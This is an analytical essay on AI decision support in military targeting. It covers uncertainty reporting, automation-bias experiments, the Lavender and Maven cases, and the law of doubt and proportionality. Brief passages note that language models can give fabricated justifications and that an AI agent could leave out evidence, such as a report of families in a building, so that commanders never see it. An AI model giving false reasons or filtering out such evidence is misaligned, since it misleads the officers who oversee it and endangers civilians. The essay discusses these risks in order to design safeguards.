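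The last line comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a night of drone video would show military visitors at 70 per cent of real command posts and at 20 per cent of other buildings. Seeing visitors would multiply the odds that the building is a command post by 3.5, raising the probability from 40 to 70 per cent. Seeing none would multiply the odds by 0.375, lowering the probability to 20 per cent. The chance of seeing visitors is 40 per cent, so the average future estimate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20, or 40 per cent. This equals the current estimate, as Friedman and Zeckhauser's check requires.

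The uncertainty report covers one claim, so the staff would need to fill in a second form on whether families are inside, even though the informant's report is relevant to both claims.

### Time, and the reasons a model gives

At about 240 words a minute, a commander can read the eight-item report in roughly half a minute. At the rate of the 2026 campaign against Iran, about 340 strikes a day, the reading would take nearly three hours a day, which several people could share. At the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process, it would take about 42 hours, and lack of time becomes a serious objection to the report. But an officer who doesn't have half a minute to read the report on a building also doesn't have time to weigh the danger to the people in it.

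Software can fill in the dates, runs and votes, so staff would mainly have to state the claim and judge how well the tests fit. For an urgent case, they could put the essentials first: "This is about 40 per cent likely to be a command post today. Families are reported inside. Drone watch tonight could change this estimate." Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence to executives visually where possible. A bar marked at 40 per cent would be quick to read, but it could not show what the dissenting agent had found.

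The other objection is that the reasons agents write down, including the dissent, may not be the ones that produced their answers. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications. Checking these reasons may also become harder as models improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight methods would work as models become more capable, and what could weaken those methods.

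Staff can check most of the report, including the test record, the age of the image, the number of runs and the first votes, without relying on a model's account of itself. The fifth agent's words are useful because they point to an informant's report, which staff can read. The informant's report is evidence about the building even if something else caused the agent to object.

Staff can also test a stated reason by changing the input. If an agent's stated reason for identifying a headquarters is its antennas, staff can blank them out in the image and run the agent again several times. If the answer stays the same, the agent did not need the antennas to reach it. If the answer changes, the antennas probably mattered, although the blank patch itself may have affected the result. Staff should keep what the agents wrote and use it to decide what to check, but should not raise the probability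 merely because the reasons sound convincing.

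## How people use scores and disagreement

A clear uncertainty report helps only if the commander gives each item about the right weight. People can follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias also includes failing to act, as when an officer overlooks a real command post because the software did not flag it.

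### An experiment with army cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to judge whether each was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features obscured. They gave a first answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

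They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022:

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice (share of the same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
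| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. But the rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

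One such difference is skill. The civilians' practice score was barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain it, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

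The experiment by Kahn and colleagues provides little evidence about how often people reject right advice that contradicts them. They conclude that both groups rejected right advice more readily than they accepted wrong advice, and the figures of about 45 per cent look like evidence of widespread algorithm aversion, but the comparison seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four-ninths of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the comparison. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. Most of those cadets had probably identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

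Kahn and colleagues call their well-tested advisers "high-confidence", but participants saw no score. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while civilians switched about equally often for both. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not make them more accurate here because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right. Their response is some evidence that officers will use a system's test record if a report includes it. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its table, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.

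The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In that survey, automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A short introductory course on AI could therefore leave officers trusting it too much.

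A more accurate system can also make its users less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a system is wrong about 20 buildings in 100 and reviewers catch 10 of the errors. A better version is wrong about only 10, but reviewers grow complacent and catch one. Testing the software without its users would show errors falling by half, but the number that get past reviewers would fall only from 10 to nine.

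### What a displayed score changes

Several experiments have found that confidence scores change how often people accept an AI's advice but do not improve their decisions. In one by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI, so low scores led them to rely on their own judgement where it was weakest. The same could happen in targeting if an enemy's disguise fools both the software and the analyst.

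Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones. Rechkemmer and Yin found that people's acceptance of recommendations depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Targeting staff rarely learn whether a recommendation was right, so they may have little besides the stated confidence to judge it by.

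Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether expressions of doubt help. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from their puzzle task and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece. With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78 per cent of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. In another version, the AI described each piece precisely and expressed doubt on turns the researchers knew were wrong. Participants then accepted 36 per cent of the wrong placements but still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones.

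A real system cannot reliably identify which of its answers are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues placed expressions of doubt according to the model's uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at finding errors. Participants deferred to these doubts but did not make better decisions. Expressions of doubt are useful to the extent that they appear more often beside wrong recommendations than right ones.

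The same test applies to a second AI that disagrees with the first. None of these experiments gave people two conflicting AI opinions, but the error rates calculated earlier indicate how well disagreement would flag mistakes. Two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions, with an error correlation of 0.4, are both wrong on 10.4 per cent, so each is wrong alone on 9.6 per cent. The second model would therefore disagree with 48 per cent of the first model's errors and 12 per cent of its correct answers, which makes its disagreement a far better warning than doubts placed almost at random. However, when the models disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and when they agree, they are still wrong 13 per cent of the time.

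It is uncertain how officers would use a warning that the models disagree. It could prompt them to check the evidence, because they would no longer have a single AI recommendation to follow. They might instead follow the model with the higher score, or ignore both. An experiment that gave Kahn and colleagues' participants two advisers instead of one could settle much of this.

### Reading the display

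People also have to notice a score and understand it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing probabilities for aided target recognition, in which software suggests what a detected object is. Users watched a simulated battle on a military map display. One design printed each probability on a label, and the other used a dot that the user had to hover over for details. The experimenters paused the simulation at decision points to measure how well users understood the situation. Users did best with the labels, which ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities.

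The sample was small, and a score on a screen helps only if the officer understands what it refers to. A label of 0.87 beside the example building would not help an officer who thought the score for the vehicles was a score for the command post.

Professional experience does not guarantee that people read uncertainty correctly. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that forecast how many nurses a hospital ward would need. It showed ranges meant to contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time. Healthcare professionals often misread the ranges, and the ranges also made them less confident in their decisions. They liked the explanations that came with the system's advice, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they followed it.

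Showing uncertainty as a frequency may help people judge how much to rely on an AI. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw uncertainty in this form. For a building, that would mean writing "of 100 buildings like this one, about 40 are command posts" instead of "40%". The developer would also have to decide which buildings count as similar.

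### A score that changes the reader's own confidence

An officer's opinion is most useful as a check on the software when it is independent of its output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict strangers' incomes and state how sure they were. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and another 40 alone. Their confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there when they worked alone again. Telling participants immediately whether each decision was correct weakened the effect.

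Suppose an analyst would have put the chance that the example building is a command post at 60 per cent, but saw the software's score of 0.87 first and said 75 per cent. The commander now seems to have two favourable opinions, one from the analyst and one from the software, although the software's score raised the analyst's estimate. The staff can avoid this by having the analyst write down an estimate before seeing the score. Kahn and colleagues similarly collected a first answer before giving any advice. The record would also show how far each analyst tends to move towards the software's score.

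### Lavender: seconds of review or an accepted error rate

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publication +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said the army had approved this use after a sample check found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time.

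The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. But they discuss this only briefly, and the early reports came from officers describing their own work. Practice may also have differed between units, so the typical review time remains in dispute.

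The two accounts call for different remedies. If officers approved wrong targets because they trusted Lavender and barely looked, the problem was automation bias, and more time or better training might have reduced it. If commanders had decided to accept one error in ten, officers could follow the procedure and still approve thousands of wrong targets, since ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, placing the fault with the organisation when its procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

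Even on the first account, longer reviews would have helped only if officers had used the time to examine relevant evidence. Checking that a person is a man does not show whether he belongs to an armed group, and most people such a system wrongly marks will probably be men.

### Maven's early use in Somalia

Field data could in principle show whether officers with AI support make fewer mistakes that kill civilians. Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars. Shabibi's Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), says the software reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017, a date it takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

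Airwars compared the strikes it had attributed to US forces in the two years before and after that date. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries also rose, from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

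Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 of 64 to somewhat more than 30 of 153, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Maven was also only one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". US forces there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon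 rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that counts of U.S. strikes in Somalia may include other countries' strikes, because several countries operate there. But the United States has a history of presenting its covert strikes as someone else's, so leaving out doubtful cases could make the count too low.

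The comparison therefore cannot show whether Maven caused or prevented civilian deaths. A better test would compare strikes with and without AI support in the same months and under the same rules. Only the armed forces could supply the records, and they may not have them. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), a senior US official credited AI with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. US Central Command later said that it "did not know".

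Software can correctly detect a vehicle, and the detection can lead to an attack, but someone still has to establish who is inside. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat lost an arm, and the two friends with him died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

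### The Vincennes and Flight 655

Rejecting correct information from a machine can be just as deadly as accepting incorrect information. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

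The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower account. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending, and one linked it to a code that suggested an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack might have distorted how the crew took in the data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the flight lasted only about seven minutes.

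The crew had correct data but passed incorrect reports to the captain. Strictly, this was not algorithm aversion, because Aegis had not recommended treating the aircraft as an airliner. Greater trust in automation might not have helped unless someone had compared the reports with the recorded altitude. A modern system could make that comparison automatically and warn that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew would still need to notice and believe the warning during a battle.

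### When an approval is a judgement

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came from universities, research institutes and groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They were giving opinions rather than new measurements, but the cadet and puzzle experiments also suggest that a person's presence is a poor guarantee of control.

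An officer's approval is a judgement if the officer would have refused given different evidence. The officer therefore needs enough time to read the evidence and to ask for more when it is doubtful. The officer also needs information that the system did not select, such as the original image or a report from another unit. Without that information, the officer can check whether a recommendation fits the evidence on the screen, but cannot discover that something is missing from it.

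The officer must have the authority to refuse a target, in practice as well as under the rules. If officers must explain every refusal to a superior in writing but can approve with one click, a tired officer has a reason to approve doubtful targets. Requiring the same short explanation for both would remove that difference.

Finally, officers must refuse some recommendations. Suppose 30 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. An officer who has approved a thousand in a row has almost certainly approved many wrong ones, even if the procedure allows refusal. Counting refusals is not enough, because an officer who approves 78 per cent of both right and wrong recommendations refuses 22 in every 100, yet 30 per cent of the approved targets are still wrong. If the officer instead approves 74 per cent of the right ones and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, the rates in the puzzle experiment with well-placed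 doubts, about 52 right targets and 11 wrong ones are approved, and the share that are wrong falls to 17 per cent.

An armed force can measure how well officers catch a system's errors by including recommendations it knows to be wrong in exercises. If officers reject the wrong recommendations no more often than the right ones, their approval doesn't make a target more likely to be correct. The test should run at the pace of a real campaign, because officers who catch errors when they have ten minutes per case may miss them when they have one.

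### Whether agents leave anything to judge

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some AI agents make human judgement "substantively ineffectual", even when a person approves every strike. The argument concerns agents that combine battlefield data or manage operations. Such an agent can decide which sensor to use next and when to consult a person. It can also interpret conflicting reports, divide a commander's goal into smaller ones, and draw on its memory of earlier cases. These abilities make agents useful to an armed force, but each also moves a decision from a person to the software.

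Davidovic sets a modest requirement that human judgement form at least part of the explanation of why one target was struck and not another. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor considers the evidence carefully and charges an innocent person. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake. In Davidovic's view, a commander who reasons over data chosen by an AI agent is in the prosecutor's position.

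Davidovic rejects the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic argues that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans can end up so far from what anyone intended that their intention doesn't explain the result. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. But they would need another AI system to interpret its choices, because it makes too many too quickly for a person to follow.

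Commanders relied on information that others selected long before AI, and the police officer in the example is a person. Davidovic's argument can accommodate this, because a staff officer who leaves out a report has at least made a human judgement that others can question. But the commander's own position is still less new than the argument may suggest. Davidovic also acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents.

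Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful, and take the cadets' results as initial evidence that people with the right training can use military AI safely and effectively. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the figures on wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, where the cadets could check the advice against a picture of the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because a hidden feature made this check impossible. Davidovic expects commanders to lack such independent evidence. The results therefore support training officers to check advice when they have independent evidence, but offer little reassurance about officers who see only what an agent has chosen.

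Design can restore some of that evidence. Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, along with tests of people and machines working together. An armed force could use ordinary code to send every report of civilians at a proposed target straight to the commander. It could also have analysts check a random sample of recommendations against the original records and count how often an agent had left out something important. Neither measure requires anyone to follow every step of the agent's work.

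In the building example, an agent might discard the newer report that families had moved in because it came from a single unconfirmed informant. The commander would then see a satellite image, a score of 0.87 and no dissent, and would not learn about the families even after an hour of thought. The fixed rule would ensure that the report reached the commander regardless of the agent's assessment.

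## Doubt in the law of targeting

Once the informant's report reaches the commander, the chance that the example building is a command post is about 40 per cent. International humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces fight, determines whether the commander may attack it. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Customary law binds states without a treaty because states generally follow it and regard it as obligatory.

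### What the Protocol requires

Under Article 52, a building may be attacked only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house is not military by nature, so its status usually depends on whether the enemy is using it now or will use it later. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives the example of a house that was once a command centre but may no longer be one.

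Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. For example, watching a building by drone overnight is feasible if a drone is available and the commander can wait, but not if soldiers are under fire from the building.

According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the manual's examples of such checks include comparing a location with no-strike lists and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals to see whether the enemy still uses them. A scheduled review does little to verify a target if it leaves out the record that shows the change, as happened at Minab.

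Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action must presume that it is not. This presumption is a rule about how to act and implies nothing about how many such buildings the enemy actually uses.

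Article 51 adds the rule of proportionality. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule applies even if the attacker is certain that a building is a command post.

### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol does not define doubt. Taken literally, its articles would prohibit an attack if any doubt remained, but Schmitt and Schauss argue that this would contradict long-standing state practice. The delegates who drafted the treaty left the matter open, rejecting a proposal from Belgium and Britain to protect a person until there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act. There is broad agreement only on a minimum, which is that speculation is not enough.

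States have since interpreted the presumption in different ways, as Schmitt and Schauss and Nasu and Watts (2023), in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, describe:

| State or alliance | Position on doubt |
|---|---|
| Britain | The rule applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. |
| France | A reservation similarly preserves the commander's duty to protect troops. |
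| Norway | Commanders weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. |
| Denmark | People get the benefit of the doubt, but the military manual lists cases where the presumption does not apply. |
| Australia | People get the benefit of the doubt. |
| NATO, 2016 doctrine | There is a presumption for objects but not for people. |
| United States, 2015 | There is no legal presumption for people or objects. |
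| United States, 2023 | Commanders must presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise. |

Lawyers also disagree about whether the presumption is customary law. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled. Schmitt (2023), in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, considers the presumption customary and cites a 2004 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The American position is easier to establish for buildings. In 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines and booby traps that contains the same wording as Article 52, and the government told the Senate that the rule was already customary.

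### What the 2023 US revision changed

The 2015 Manual rejected the presumption on the grounds that it would demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The 2023 revision made the presumption a legal duty and the starting point for a commander's judgement. It also added the list of feasible checks.

The revision did not set a level of proof. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, and they may attack despite some doubt if they have acted in good faith and taken feasible steps to verify its status. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

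Under the Manual, being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. In reports on the use of Lavender, officers said they mainly checked that the person was a man. If that check adds almost no evidence, the case against the person rests on the software's rating and the data behind it.

Nasu and Watts argue that the revision goes further than the Protocol, because American soldiers must now presume that a person is a civilian even where they have no doubt. They fear that this will cause hesitation in combat. Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, argues in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that the change could endanger both civilians and troops. Schmitt replies that attackers already had to identify a target as military, so disciplined forces follow the presumption anyway. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of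 Changes*, considers the changes significant but confusing to apply.

The argument is also about the kind of war the United States expects. Modirzadeh (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, describes a group of American military lawyers who are preparing for large-scale war and want to keep legal interpretation from imposing what they see as unsustainable limits on commanders. If their view prevails, officers could accept more doubt without any change to the Manual's wording.

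### The reasonable commander

Courts and military lawyers judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances with the same information. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal applied this approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

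The standard excludes hindsight. If the commander had good reason to think the example building was a command post and it turns out to be a clinic, the mistake alone does not make the attack unlawful. A commander who skips an easy check and happens to be right has still failed to verify the target.

Trumbull (2025) explains in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the law judges attackers on what they knew or reasonably should have known at the time. An honest belief is not enough if no reasonable commander would have held it, and commanders cannot protect themselves by avoiding information.

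### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

Armed forces often adopt stricter standards as policy. At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces had to make a "positive identification", which they defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss warn that the term suggests a fixed legal threshold where none exists.

"Near certainty" comes from American counterterrorism policy. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty about the target and about the absence of civilian casualties before strikes outside active battlefields. President Biden adopted a similar rule in 2022. Just Security's *Assessing Biden’s New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* notes that the phrase's practical meaning was unclear, since a strike in Somalia under this standard had reportedly caused an unexpected casualty.

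President Trump rescinded Biden's rule on 30 January 2025 and restored the policy from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The New York Times reported in 2021 that the first-term policy kept near certainty about civilians as a general principle but let officials approve exceptions.

Both presidents' policies concern strikes on terrorist groups, so neither sets the standard for striking a building in a war between states. Such strikes fall under the law of war and under rules of engagement, which governments usually keep secret. The Pentagon has also withdrawn some of the policy that supplemented the law. Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that in 2025 the administration ended a programme that had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were.

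The legal and policy standards may sometimes be similar. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the law can require something close to near certainty away from active war zones. When no battle is under way, the attacker usually has more time to check.

### Does a high score satisfy the law?

A fixed threshold, such as treating any building with a score of 0.85 or more as a lawful target, would satisfy the law only if legal doubt is a probability, the score measures that probability, and one threshold suits every attack.

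Treating doubt as a probability has some support. Schmitt and Schauss include the probability of correct identification in a formula for thinking about attacks, though they warn against applying it mechanically. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work they summarise, argues for a stricter test, in which the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence to the contrary and be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. A 90 per cent estimate based on one anonymous call could be too unreliable to pass. Intelligence analysts make a similar distinction when they report probability and confidence separately.

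Even if legal doubt were only a probability, the score might measure something else. Trumbull imagines an autonomous drone that recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and a hundred school buses, it would flag about ten of each. Trumbull proposes changing how the force uses the drone, for instance by flying it at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it away from schools. The drone could therefore be lawful to use in one place and unlawful in another, with the same test results.

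The idea of a single threshold has the least support. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. In their formula, an attack is lawful if

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > weight of the harm from a mistake × probability of that harm

The probability of achieving the effect is the product of three factors: the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and how closely the target's destruction is linked to the effect. The probability of harm is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the weapon destroys the building.

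If the weapon is equally likely to destroy the building whatever it is, that chance cancels out. Let p be the probability that the building is a command post, E the value of the effect, n the strength of the link and H the weight of the harm. The condition becomes

p / (1 − p) > H / (n × E)

If the harm and the effect weigh the same and the link is perfect (n = 1), p must be above 50 per cent. If the harm weighs three times as much as the effect, p must be above 75 per cent. If they weigh the same but the enemy has a backup headquarters, so that destroying this one achieves only half the effect, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 per cent. But if the effect is worth four times the harm, the formula permits an attack whenever p is above 20 per cent, even though up to four in five such buildings would be civilian.

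That last result is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. Schmitt himself, with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, proposed in 2016 that the Manual should at least presume civilian status where most of the evidence points that way. Their proposal would protect the example building at 40 per cent, while the formula might not. Schmitt and Schauss do not claim to have settled the threshold, and they say nobody can put exact numbers on the values.

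The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn proposes several thresholds, borrowed from the American law of searches. He would allow attacks on obvious military targets with "reasonable suspicion", but require "probable cause" for objects normally in civilian use and a preponderance of evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. The table applies these approaches to the example building. Haque's test and the British manual's rule concern people, so the table extends their reasoning to a building.

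| Approach | Main test | Attack at 40 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Schauss | Value of the target against the risk of a mistake | Possibly, if the target is valuable enough |
| Corn | Probable cause | Possibly, since this is a lower standard than preponderance |
| Haque | Evidence clearly outweighs the contrary | No |
| Hathaway, Lederman and Schmitt | Civilian if most evidence points that way | No |
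| British manual | No attack if doubt is substantial | Probably not, unless troops are in danger |

A score of 0.85 would not be enough in every case under any of these approaches. An armed force could still, as an extra safeguard, forbid officers to attack when the score is below a set threshold.

### Proportionality and calculation

An attack on a target that passes these tests can still be disproportionate. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce the proportionality assessment to a computation. Armed forces have long used numbers in this assessment, such as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs higher approval. This is an administrative limit, but officers can come to treat any number below it as acceptable. Dorsey argues that AI will strengthen this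 habit because it supplies numbers faster and for more targets, leaving less room for legal and ethical judgement.

Software can help with part of the task. If six people live in the example building and are at home on eight evenings out of ten, an evening strike that killed everyone inside would cause 4.8 civilian deaths on average. If they are at home on only two mornings out of ten, a morning strike would lower the average to 1.2. A commander who ignored such estimates would be less able to protect the families.

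But 1.2 deaths and a day's disruption to the enemy's communications have no common unit, so no calculation can show whether the deaths would be excessive. A programmer who set an exchange rate between them would be making the legal judgement in advance, without knowing the circumstances of the attack. Dorsey's argument is therefore strong against software that labels an attack "proportionate" and much weaker against software that estimates casualties. Casualty estimates still need care, because an early one can anchor a commander's judgement even after new information arrives.

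### Dissent, poor calibration and ignored warnings

Commanders may act despite some doubt, so a recorded dissent does not make an attack unlawful. But the record makes it harder to claim later that the contrary evidence was unavailable. In the example, if a drone could check the informant's report tonight and nothing requires an immediate strike, attacking without that check would be hard to defend as reasonable. If the objection had been a random error that disappeared in a rerun, staff could have recorded that and proceeded.

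A force might be tempted to keep fewer records of dissent to avoid blame. The benefit would be limited because attackers are responsible for what they reasonably should have known, although investigators would find it harder to prove what information the attackers had available.

A similar problem arises when a force knows that its system's scores are miscalibrated. Suppose its tests show that only 60 per cent of city buildings scored 0.87 are command posts. An officer who treats the score as an 87 per cent probability is relying on a figure the force knows is wrong. If nobody told the officer, the officer's belief may be reasonable, and the failure lies with those who had the test results and did not pass them on.

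Articles of War's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) supports this reasoning by analogy. The Manual treats training and other measures against cognitive bias as more than the law requires. The commentary argues instead that the duty to take feasible precautions includes reducing a bias if a force knows that it causes misidentification and knows how to reduce it. The commentary concerns human bias, but a known error in a score is at least as easy to correct.

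Ignoring an AI warning could also be unreasonable. Suppose a system warns that a building may be a school, and such warnings are right one time in ten. Checking a map takes a few minutes and would prevent one attack on a school for every ten warnings. A commander who has those minutes has little excuse for not checking, even though the warning is usually wrong. But in a fight like that of the Vincennes, a reasonable officer might not have time to resolve every conflict in the data.

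Because the legal presumption favours civilian status, a recommendation to attack needs stronger evidence than a warning that the target may be civilian. Weak evidence can justify another look at the target, but not a strike.

### Who answers for the decision

None of the national policies compared here transfers legal responsibility to software. They differ mainly in what they require of the people who build and use it.

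The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Software that finds targets as part of a weapon may come under the directive, but a separate decision-support system that recommends a building to a planning staff is not clearly a weapon, so the directive may not apply to it. The law of war still applies to the officer who approves the strike, but there is no equally clear rule on how to design and test the software that shaped the decision.

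There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The definition matters for systems such as Maven, which can send firing orders to artillery after a human approves.

Australia's March 2026 policy covers the military use of AI in general. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, it requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and controls proportionate to the risk. It also restates Australia's duty under Article 36 of the Protocol to review new weapons and methods of warfare. It does not specify what a commander must do before acting on an AI recommendation.

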